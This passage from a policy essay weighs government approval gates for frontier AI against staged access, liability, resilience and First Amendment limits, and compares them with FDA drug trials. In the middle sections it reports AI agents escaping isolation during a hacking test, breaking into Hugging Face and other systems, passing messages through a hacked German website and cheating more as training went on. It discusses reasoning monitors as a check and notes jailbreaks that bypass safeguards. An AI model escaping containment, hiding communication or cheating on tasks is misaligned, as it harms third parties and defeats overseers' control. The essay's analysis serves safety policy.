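Stelling and colleagues scored what the frameworks contained, which may be better or worse than what the companies did, so a score of 34% doesn't mean that Anthropic was a third as safe as it should have been. They looked more at whether a commitment was present than at how good it was. The scoring involved judgment, and the benchmark came from earlier work led by one of the paper's authors. The scores also predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite. Even so, wording problems such as "sufficiently minimize" in the Astra case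 are easy to check.

### Releasing a model in stages

Instead of releasing a model to everyone or keeping it to themselves, developers can use staged access, releasing it to successively larger or less vetted groups of users. OpenAI staged its release of GPT-2, an early text generator, in 2019. It worried that people would use the model to produce misleading text at scale, so in February it published only a small version. It released larger ones over the following months and the full model in November.

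In 2026 developers have more often used staged access to separate groups of users. Anthropic did this first with Claude Mythos Preview. Its November announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, describes two versions of one underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

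OpenAI took a similar approach with Astra. It released the model broadly but limited its most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers, and planned to admit more people working on defence through a programme called Daybreak Blue. It warned that the safeguards for everyone else would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security. OpenAI accepted these small false stops to reduce the chance of a false pass.

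Staged access gives defenders time to fix flaws before attackers have the same tools. It also lets the developer learn from a small group and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. But when two versions share one underlying model, they differ mainly in their safeguards. A jailbreak that works on Fable could give the public some of what Anthropic reserves for vetted organisations, and a reported jailbreak led to the withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June.

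### Laws that hold companies to their own promises

Some governments require publication but not approval. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that covers internal use of their models as well as releases. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that the law is unclear about what counts as a violation. New York enacted a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. In the European Union, companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria.

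OpenAI (2026) responded in May with a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices fit the California law and the EU code. The company kept the Preparedness Framework as the basis for its own decisions and for practices that go beyond what the law requires.

An early dispute shows how hard enforcement could be. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments, and possibly SB 53, when it released a new coding model. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company denied the accusation.

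A law like this also encourages vague promises, because a company that promises only to test "as appropriate," rather than to run a specific test before every release, almost can't break its promise. If fines are the main sanction, lawyers will advise companies to promise less. The EU code partly avoids this problem by specifying what a framework must contain.

### Who checks, and what they may publish

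Until recently, outside evaluators often worked on whatever terms the developer offered. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's methods for testing gpt-oss, an open-weight model, and recommended clearer criteria for the company's thresholds. METR compared the published paper with an earlier draft to show how OpenAI had followed up. OpenAI considers drafts confidential and asked METR to remove the comparison. METR did so, though it says its conclusions stayed the same.

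Developers had similar powers in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Any company could withdraw partway through for any reason and could redact non-public information about itself. METR mentioned a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. As a result, some of the details supporting its main claims were removed without any note.

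Outside evaluators gained more access in October 2026, when Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. According to its *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, while its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. Five days later METR published a critical review of part of Anthropic's risk report, so an assessor with this kind of access was at least willing to criticise the company publicly.

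OpenAI followed in November with four embedded assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. If a delay pushes a report on a model's safeguards to two months after the release, the report can still embarrass the company and improve the next model, but it comes too late to block the release.

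Anthropic has also set rules for outside reviews of its Risk Reports. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the company asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. But it guarantees a full review only if the report both covers a model that can automate AI research and leaves out information a safety researcher would need. Anthropic can commission reviews in other cases, and a trust that helps oversee the company can demand one.

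### Federal checks that stop short of approval

Congress could require outside checks and still let developers release models without a licence. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would create a federal regulator and a system of evaluations. The developer would decide whether to release a model unless the government blocked it.

OpenAI has proposed a mandatory federal evaluation that would not give the government a veto over release. This would go further than a duty to publish, because a developer couldn't avoid an unwelcome test by not running it. The government would also learn about a dangerous model before the public could use it. But the developer could still release the model after a bad result, and would have the strongest reason to when a competitor was about to release something similar.

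Anthropic's own policy suggests a stronger check, in which third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate. The policy says this is probably the best way to carry out its recommendations for the industry. Auditors and standards bodies could do this voluntarily in the short run. If a government later made these decisions binding before release, the result would be very close to approval regulation.

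## The case against approval before release

Most opponents of approval regulation accept that frontier models can be dangerous. In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, Daniel Castro calls the fear of AI-assisted cyberattacks legitimate. He wrote it for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, in May 2026, soon after Kevin Hassett said that new models should be "proven safe" like drugs. Opponents doubt that anyone can prove a general-purpose model safe, and they don't trust the government with the power to decide.

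### Safe for what?

A regulator approves a drug for a stated use. Doctors accept the risk that cisplatin will damage a patient's hearing because it treats cancer, but nobody would accept that risk from a headache pill.

A frontier model has no stated use. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay responding to Hassett, describes such models as general-purpose tools with countless safe uses and some dangerous ones, and asks what "safe" would mean for a tool like that and who would define it. For example, a model that can find a flaw in a hospital's software can help the hospital's technicians repair it or help a thief break in. An examiner who confirms this skill still doesn't know which use will be more common.

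The risk from a model depends on who uses it and what they connect it to. For this reason, *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) concludes that tests before release have limited power to predict risk. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give a medical example in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in internal validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. This supports the opponents' point about early tests, but it is also a reason to try such a tool in a few hospitals before selling it to the rest, which would be a condition on one particular use.

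Supporters of approval can reply that a regulator could test for a few catastrophic dangers, as developers already do, instead of certifying a model as safe for everything. It could then refuse any model that gives real help with a biological weapon. This answers much of the objection. But a pass would then mean only that examiners hadn't found those dangers, which is much less than "proven safe". In cybersecurity, the regulator would also still face the problem that the same skill is both useful and dangerous.

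### Restricting many people to stop a few

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that limits on release burden the companies that make tools and the public that would have used them, rather than the people who cause the harm. They think such limits need an especially strong justification when the harm is only anticipated, or when the government bypasses normal lawmaking. A licensing law would restrict companies before any harm had occurred, but Congress would at least have debated and passed it.

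Suppose 10,000 people want a model's help in finding software flaws, and ten of them are criminals who would each carry out one attack. Withholding the model from everyone prevents ten attacks and deprives 9,990 people of a useful tool. That is worthwhile only if a typical attack does more than 999 times as much harm as a typical honest use does good. If half the criminals can use another model instead, the threshold rises to 1,998. A biological attack could easily be that harmful, but many crimes people commit with AI are not.

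### Political pressure and capture

Castro argues that technical decisions become political once companies need permission to release a model. Castro thinks Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War would have looked very different if the government could easily have held up all the company's commercial releases. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also expects an AI regulator to punish companies out of political favour. It considers the risk of retaliation especially high because AI can produce expressive content. If a chatbot often criticises the president, for instance, the White House has a motive to find fault with the chatbot's safety tests.

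The administration's export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 gave opponents of licensing an example of government pressure on a developer. The administration lifted the controls after the company agreed to work with the government on future releases. AEI's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* says the Commerce Department "strong-armed" Anthropic into changing its safety protocols. But the department acted without a licensing law, so Congress can't prevent such pressure merely by declining to pass one.

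Cato considers FDA-style approval a bad way to govern AI but thinks the informal system is worse. A formal system would require officials to publish their reasons, tie decisions to specific risks and let companies appeal. Cato therefore wants Congress to pass a law that applies only to significant risks and limits what regulators can do. Londono (2026) warned in an October Cato post, *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, that the government's power to punish AI companies still had few clear limits.

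A regulator can also end up favouring the companies it regulates. The essay against an FDA for AI argues that large developers can afford lawyers and survive a delay, while start-ups, university labs and open-source developers can't. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) similarly warns that gated releases and export controls could concentrate power in a few companies and US agencies. A scheme like the one in *Certified Safe*, which covers only the largest projects, would spare most small developers the paperwork. But one office would still deal with the same few companies year after year, which makes it easier for them to become too close.

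### Getting new tools to defenders

An approval rule that keeps a model from everyone also keeps it from the people who protect computer systems. Kapoor and Narayanan compare AI with fuzzers, programs that feed software large numbers of unusual inputs to see what breaks. Anyone can download a fuzzer, and for years these programs have found flaws at a scale no human can match. Defenders benefited because they had the same tools as attackers and better access to the systems they were testing. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that earlier transitions were painful, and that for a time 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

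Anthropic's handling of Mythos supports part of this argument. On 7 April 2026 the company gave the model to about 50 industry partners so they could strengthen their defences, under a programme called Project Glasswing (Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*). But these defenders had a head start only because Anthropic kept the model from everyone else. The need to equip defenders is therefore a good argument for staging access rather than delaying everyone equally. A licensing law could give defenders access during the review, as Third Way's proposal would.

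### What opponents would do instead

Opponents of approval before release would rely instead on voluntary testing, quick responses to incidents, liability, rules for particular uses and stronger defences. Supporters of approval reply that these measures act only after harm has begun. This objection is stronger against some measures, such as incident response, than against others, such as voluntary testing, which can take place before release.

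Castro wants Congress to give CAISI more money to test frontier models in partnership with developers, most of whom already take part voluntarily. These tests can happen before release, but a developer can ignore a bad result, and the government may then be unable to act until something goes wrong. Opponents of mandatory approval answer that a warning is useful even if the government can't block the release. Kapoor and Narayanan consider voluntary testing a fairly mild intervention and think it could give defenders more time to prepare.

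The essay against an FDA for AI also argues that the government should respond rapidly to concrete threats. This means waiting for a threat to appear, but a developer that runs a model on its own computers can quickly add a safeguard or cut off access, so the response to a small first incident can prevent many later ones. This approach doesn't work if the model is open-weight or the first incident is a catastrophe. It also requires officials who understand the technology, and a July 2026 Lawfare article was still urging the administration to bring more technical talent into government.

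Liability applies after harm occurs, but the prospect of paying can change what a company does beforehand. If a developer faces a 1% chance of causing $10 billion in damage, its expected liability is $100 million, so it should be willing to spend up to that much to remove the risk. The incentive weakens when the damage would exceed what the company could pay. A company worth $1 trillion that might cause $10 trillion in damage has reason to spend only a tenth of what the risk justifies.

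A court must also agree that the developer is responsible. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* covers a lawsuit by a woman who says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack that killed her husband at Florida State University. She argues that the First Amendment's protection of free speech doesn't shield OpenAI from responsibility. A broad free-speech defence could weaken liability as well as licensing, which is a problem for people who oppose licensing on free-speech grounds and offer liability as the alternative.

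*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) reports that people who want to regulate particular uses of AI say this leaves developers free to experiment. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves would rather regulate large developers as companies. A rule about a use can take effect before any harm occurs. A bank regulator, for example, could require the payment assistant to pass its 300 fraud tests before it sends money. But criminals won't ask for permission before using AI. Such rules can also face free-speech challenges. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, has sued to block a Minnesota law against "nudification" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people. Mike Masnick, who writes for the tech blog Techdirt and dislikes these apps, thinks the law is far too broad and clearly unconstitutional.

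### The case for resilience

The objection about acting too late doesn't apply to defences that governments build before an attack. Kapoor and Narayanan define resilience as a system's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. They would pay security experts to find flaws in the systems of schools, hospitals and power grids, as well as technology companies. They would also screen orders for synthetic biology products and track access to dangerous materials to guard against biological attacks. These defences help whether the attacker uses an American model, a foreign one or no AI at all.

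Kapoor and Narayanan call nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous abilities out of most people's hands, brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. They think publicly available models are at most a few months behind the frontier, so governments would need more and more control, including limits on open-weight models, to keep those abilities from spreading. They argue that if a restriction delays the spread by only a few months, the urgent task is to use that time to build defences.

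Building them has been slow. The two researchers admit that governments' record on resilience is underwhelming, partly because resilience requires many agencies and organisations to cooperate, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a company. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) warns that US critical infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can protect it against the risks. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) adds that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent problem, in which case a country's gains from AI will depend partly on how well it copes with them.

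Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, agrees that trying to stop the spread of AI won't work but says that rejecting this approach isn't enough, because society needs another solution if developers are on track to build AI that people could misuse catastrophically. Toner proposes preparing during "adaptation buffers", the time between when an ability first appears and when it becomes widely available. A short delay before release could lengthen that time, so release gates and resilience can work together.

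Kapoor and Narayanan made a broader case for resilience in November, when they and Rishi Bommasani announced a research organisation called STABL. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), the three favour many kinds of defence and say that resilience "must become central". They expect highly capable models to remain widely available. None of their four founding theses mentions government approval before release. They criticise people who rely mainly on slowing AI progress to keep society safe, but write that slowing the pace of change "can buy valuable time". Kapoor and Narayanan argued more directly against release restrictions in their earlier essay, though they accepted that limits on access might help in the short run.

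### Would a licence restrict speech?

In the United States, a court could strike down a licensing law as a prior restraint, a government order that forbids expression before it happens. Someone libeled by a newspaper can sue after publication, but a law requiring editors to get official approval before printing anything would almost certainly be unconstitutional. Castro compares AI models to publishing and speech, and notes that the country has long rejected requiring government approval for either.

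Courts presume that prior restraints are invalid, but the government can occasionally overcome that presumption. In 1971 the government failed to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart could not say that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. In 1979 a federal judge blocked a magazine article about the design of the hydrogen bomb, though the government dropped the case after another publication printed similar information. An AI regulator might cite that decision, but the hydrogen bomb's power was well known, while the regulator would often be relying on a forecast of what an AI system could do.

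Courts haven't settled whether these rules cover a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. In the 1990s the State Department refused to let Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student, publish an encryption program. A federal appeals panel ruled that the program's source code was protected speech because cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another. The court later withdrew the opinion and the government settled, but other courts have adopted similar reasoning. CDT, a civil liberties group, told the government that it might have to tailor any limits on open models to satisfy the First Amendment (CDT, 2024).

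In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, law professor Rozenshtein (2024) argues against such a right because weights are billions of numbers that even an expert can't read, and their main purpose is to tell a computer what to do. But he accepts that a restriction might violate users' rights if it kept them from using a model, just as the government couldn't ban the sale of a video game. That exception could matter for approval before release, which keeps the public from using a new model in any form until it is approved.

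The argument that a model's outputs are speech is more intuitive, because most of them are words. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that people have a right to receive these outputs even if the speaker isn't human. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people confirm to the post office that they wanted to receive foreign political propaganda. Barthold also compares a developer's choice of training data and filters to a newspaper's editorial control, and warns that without protection the government could dictate what chatbots say. But in a lawsuit over a boy's suicide, which later settled, a federal judge questioned whether "words strung together by an LLM" were speech. Law professor Alexander Tsesis argues that models lack the intention and consciousness of human speakers, which is relevant to whether the First Amendment covers their outputs (Legal Theory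 Blog, *Tsesis on Algorithmic Models and the Freedom of Speech*, 2026).

Even if weights and outputs are speech, courts could still uphold a licensing law. They are more lenient towards rules that don't depend on the content of speech. In 2001 an appeals court accepted that code for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld a ban on distributing it, because the ban targeted what the code did. A regulator could make the same argument for a test of whether a model breaks into other computers.

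A test of whether a model gives instructions for a biological weapon is harder to defend, because it depends on the content of the model's output. The government would have to show that the rule was narrowly drawn to serve a compelling interest. Few rules meet that standard, but in 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on helping terrorist groups, even by teaching them to resolve conflicts peacefully. It didn't require proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. A law limited to weapons that could kill large numbers of people would therefore have a better chance of being upheld than one that covered harmful output in general.

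*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) finds it unclear whether weights are speech but still recommends including First Amendment protections in any licensing system. When a licence depends on the content of speech, courts expect clear standards, a prompt decision and a chance to go before a judge. They also expect the government to justify a refusal, whereas a drug company must prove that its product is safe. An AI regulator that had to justify refusals might have to approve a model because it couldn't show the model was dangerous, even if the developer hadn't shown it was safe.

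## The case for gates on training and internal use

A licence to release a model would take effect only when the developer wanted to release it, which some people think is too late. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a primer from the evaluation group Apollo Research, points out that companies will first use the most advanced AI systems internally. This internal deployment can continue for as long as the developer likes, whether or not it ever releases the model to the public.

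Most rules contain little about internal use. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, examined American and European rules as they stood in 2025 and found that they focus on systems for outside users. Some are ambiguous about whether they cover internal systems. California's law requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased models from theft, as Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* explains, but developers can continue their work without anyone approving the description.

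### What can go wrong before release

A release gate doesn't stop a thief from copying an unreleased model and running it without safeguards. If the regulator takes six months to decide, the developer has to guard the model for six more months.

The model can also do harm while the developer is using it. If the vendor of the payment assistant tries it out on the company's own bank account, the assistant could pay a forged invoice before the vendor has any customers.

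The last danger is that a model speeds up work on its successor. Suppose a company uses a new model in its own research for six months before release, and the model makes that research 50% faster. The company would do nine months' work on the next model in that time. If a regulator then took four more months to decide on the release, the company would have done 15 months' work in ten. The regulator's delay would keep the model from the public without slowing the company's research. Anthropic warned in June 2026 that AI systems might soon be able to improve themselves without human oversight. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026) reports that the company wanted a globally coordinated agreement to pause or slow the development of new frontier models.

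### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, running them as agents that work through long tasks on their own. It meant to keep them cut off from the internet, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face while looking for answers to the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained some private data, and took full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they also got into an account at another service and the systems of a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company.

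An internal research model did most of this. OpenAI's first statement, *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident*, called it a "pre-release" model, but the August account says OpenAI never intended to release it. If so, a release gate would never have applied to it.

GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and its agents copied some of Hugging Face's private test data to a public page. Lewis Silkin's *Houdini meet AI agents* (2026), a law firm's note from 23 July, describes Sol as recently released, so a release gate could have covered it. But the agents in the test ran with weaker safeguards than the public version, so an examiner's approval of that version would not have applied to OpenAI's internal use of Sol.

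OpenAI had warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and Axios reports that the staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the evaluation. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were responsible.

### The German website

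An earlier incident came to light in September. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI agents hacked into a German website in May and used it as a message board. OpenAI executives had known for weeks and kept it secret.

Irwin doesn't say whether the public could already use the models involved. In May OpenAI was training research models that it never meant to release, and some agents running on them reached the internet that month, but they may not have been the agents on the German site. If they were the same agents, a release gate could not have applied. If the agents on the site were running on a released model, a gate could have caught the problem, provided the examiners had thought to test for it. In either case, if incidents had to be reported to the government, it would have learned about this one before journalists reported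 it.

People disagree about how much these events matter. Irwin quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, one of the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident, as saying it felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya called the alarm "another Covid hoax". But the case for earlier gates doesn't depend on Cotra being right, because a model with no customers broke into another company's servers, and a rule about releases would not have applied.

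### Would an earlier gate have stopped it?

The break-in happened during a safety test, which complicates the case for earlier gates. A rule requiring tests before internal use would have required OpenAI to run a very similar test. The gate would have helped only if it covered the test itself, including how well OpenAI isolated the agents and who was watching them.

OpenAI's investigation suggests what such a gate could have achieved. The company had automated monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these evaluations. It estimates that the monitoring it had in place by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it knew about the incident. The company also found that running a model with the public ChatGPT's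 software and instructions could make it over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the hacking test.

Testers need a model that rarely refuses, but they can leave the monitoring on. A rule requiring monitoring during every hacking test would have used some of OpenAI's computing power and quite possibly prevented the break-in.

OpenAI has since adopted such a rule. Models at least as capable as Sol may use tools in training or evaluations only with this monitoring on. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. As with the payment assistant, the default is the cautious option, but OpenAI wrote this rule and can change it.

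### The SAFE AI Act

A discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal as well as external deployment, whereas the MONITOR Act's licence is for release. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released the draft on 2 December 2026, in a news release carried by Targeted News Service. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary would decide whether to block a release.

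The draft also addresses how fast AI develops. Hashim and colleagues report that CAISI could make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing a model. For example, it might limit a company to twice the computing power of the last model that evaluators examined. CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

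If the draft law had been in force in July, its effect on the Hugging Face incident would have depended partly on what counts as internal deployment. OpenAI was still training and testing its research model, and a company in that position could argue that it hadn't deployed anything. Evaluators inside OpenAI might have seen the warnings in May and June, but OpenAI's own staff saw them and carried on, so the evaluators would have needed better judgment than the staff. The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, which gives a company a reason to be careful even where no gate applies.

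The legislation outlined in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) would give the commerce secretary the power to issue emergency halts almost immediately, targeted at models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Within two days of OpenAI's announcement, other House members had proposed a similar "kill switch" bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*). An emergency halt works only if someone detects the danger, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says OpenAI didn't know about the breach until a week after it happened.

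Most of the draft's other measures would take 18 months to start, about 20 times as long as OpenAI took to release Astra after first warning about it. Hashim and colleagues call the wait the bill's biggest problem. Some delay is hard to avoid, because CAISI would have to write standards and hire people who can apply them, but developers could build and replace several generations of models in the meantime.

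### Slowing down, or stopping

Many people who build these systems want the government to be able to slow the whole field. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). The list of signatories later grew to more than 1,300 and included chief executives and chief scientists.

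The statement's signatories want the tools for a slowdown to exist in case one becomes necessary, but they aren't asking for a slowdown now (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). This limited request made it easier for people with different views to sign, but it leaves out most of what a capability gate needs, such as what would trigger the slowdown and what evidence would end it.

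A lab that slows down alone falls behind (Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026), which is partly why the signatories are asking for outside help. Sam Altman said after the break-in that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare. In September, a few days after OpenAI released Astra, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer (Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

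The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September, would ban AI that far exceeds human abilities and temporarily pause advanced AI development. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, 2026) reports that the bill would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits. Unlike a gate, a permanent ban would stay in place whatever the evidence of safety. Supporters can answer that nobody knows what evidence would show a superintelligent system to be safe, so a gate would have to stay shut anyway. The list of precursor traits matters more in the short run, because a list that is too broad would outlaw systems people already use. Irwin expected the bill not to advance in Congress that autumn.

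### What is there to test early in training?

A model starts training as a set of more or less random numbers, so an examiner would learn nothing by testing it then. The training gate in *Certified Safe* relies on the developer's plans and security instead.

Supporters can also point to OpenAI, which held back its largest training run while it trained and tested smaller models to gather evidence before going ahead. This was a training gate, though OpenAI set it and judged for itself whether it had been met. The weakness of testing smaller models is that a larger one may do things they never did.

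Examiners could also check a model at intervals during training. When OpenAI reviewed one of the runs that produced its research model, it found that complex cheating and serious cases of agents sharing information without permission had both become more common as training went on. Somebody checking halfway through might have noticed. Of the 898 tasks in the hacking test, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. An examiner could therefore give a half-trained model some impossible tasks and see whether it gives up or starts breaking rules. But this test is obvious only in hindsight, and the next incident may have a different cause.

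### Inspecting what happens inside a company

Internal use is harder to see than a public release because it is spread over a great many experiments, most of them harmless. OpenAI's own managers missed what was happening in the company's experiments, and government evaluators would know the systems less well. The evaluators would also have to handle trade secrets, and giving a second set of people access to unreleased models creates another opportunity for theft.

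One reply is to ask companies for figures rather than try to watch everything. Representatives George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan have proposed the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which would let federal evaluators request estimates of how much AI development happens without human review. Evaluators would also test whether a model can do AI research by itself. Whitesides's office says in *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI* that no federal agency had advance sight of the July incident. But the bill relies on testing agreements between companies and the government, so it may not reach a company that hasn't signed one. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* that Americans for Responsible Innovation wants to make firms disclose how they use AI to develop new models.

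A weaker option is to have developers publish how they decide about internal use. A draft federal bill described in Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* would do this. None of these options is a gate, since a company can report an alarming figure and still proceed, but they would give a regulator some idea of where a gate was needed.

### Computing power as a trigger

A gate on training needs a trigger that works before the model exists, and computing power is the obvious candidate. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of calculations in a training run as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, or pieces of text, that the model learns from. For a model with a trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens:

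6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26

A developer can do this calculation before training starts, and a regulator can check it against the number of chips involved. A 2025 bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal uses this kind of threshold to decide which developers must submit their models for government testing, though Biometric Update describes that testing as a condition of going to market, not of training.

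The objection is that computing power is a poor proxy for danger. If better methods halve the computing power needed for a given ability every year, a developer could match the model above after three years with an eighth of the calculations, or 1.5 × 10^25, which is below a threshold of 10^26. Another problem is that OpenAI's research model drove the Hugging Face break-in even though the company says it was comparable in scale to Sol. The agents most responsible also used an extraordinary amount of reasoning, which takes computing power after training, and they pooled their work. A limit on training wouldn't account for the extra reasoning or the pooled work.

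These are strong reasons not to treat the number of calculations as a measure of safety, but weaker reasons not to use it to choose which projects to examine. Any threshold low enough to cover Sol would probably have covered the research model too, and examiners could then have tested how both behaved. A regulator could also lower the threshold as methods improve, but it would then have more projects to examine each year, many of them harmless and some run by developers who would struggle with the delay.

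## What drug trial phases caught and missed

Supporters of government approval for AI rely heavily on the example of the Food and Drug Administration. The agency's approval process has stopped some very dangerous drugs, but it has also let through drugs that killed people and others that probably did nothing.

### From animals to the market

A company first tests a new compound in the laboratory and on animals. It then sends the FDA the results and a plan for human trials, and the agency decides whether the compound is reasonably safe to try on people, as Pew Charitable Trusts' *From Lab Bench to Bedside* (2014) explains. If the FDA doesn't object within 30 days, the company may begin the trials, but it can't sell the drug until the FDA approves it. The rule for starting trials can be more lenient because the first trials expose only a few dozen closely watched volunteers.

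Animal tests are a weak guide to what happens in people. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, a 2026 review, looked at 1,257 studies of treatments for sudden injuries in small rodents and found that 20% led to human trials. Of the 83 drugs that reached those trials and had a known outcome, only three were approved as new drugs for the condition the researchers had tested. In April 2025 the FDA announced a plan to phase out some animal tests in favour of computer models and lab-grown human tissue.

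The FDA's public guide *Step 3* describes the phases of human trials that come next. In phase 1, 20 to 100 people take the drug for several months so that researchers can learn what dose the body tolerates. Most are healthy, though cancer drugs go straight to cancer patients. Phase 2 involves up to several hundred people with the disease and gives an early idea of whether the drug works. Phase 3 involves 300 to 3,000 patients for one to four years and usually compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment. After approval, the company may run phase 4 studies on several thousand more people, while the FDA collects reports of side effects.

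The company can abandon the drug at any point. The FDA can order a "clinical hold" if volunteers face unreasonable risk, and a hospital's ethics board can withdraw its approval. Large trials often have an independent safety board. Its members see the deaths and injuries in each group as they accumulate, while the doctors running the trial don't know which treatment each volunteer is getting.

### How many drugs pass

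The pass rates in the table come from Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?*, which uses data from 2014 to 2023.

| Stage | Main question | People | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | What dose can people tolerate? | 20–100 | 47% |
| Phase 2 | Does it seem to work, and what are the side effects? | Up to several hundred | 28% |
| Phase 3 | Does it help patients more than the alternative? | 300–3,000 | 55% |
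| Application | Do the benefits outweigh the risks? | No new patients | 92% |

Multiplying the four rates gives 6.7%, so about one drug in 15 that enters phase 1 reaches the market. Citeline's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*, the fuller version of the same analysis, puts the rate at 19.1% for blood disorders and 4.5% for respiratory disease. Estimates also vary by study. *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (Wong, Siah and Lo, 2018) used a much larger sample than earlier studies, covering 2000 to 2015, and found an overall rate of 13.8%. *Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal on AI-Enabled Programs* (Roland, 2026) reported that success rates across the industry had not changed from the year before.

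Companies sometimes drop drugs because a rival is ahead or the market looks too small, so the 6.7% figure does not mean that the gates stopped 14 bad drugs for every good one. Epistemic AI (2026), a software company, analysed halted phase 2 and phase 3 trials and found that many ended for business reasons.

The 92% is the most interesting figure for anyone designing a gate for AI releases. Regulators rarely have to reject a drug, because companies have already abandoned most of the weak ones after seeing their own results. Carpenter and Ezell point out that most of the cost of this kind of regulation also comes from the experiments, not from the agency's decision.

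### Thalidomide and the 1962 law
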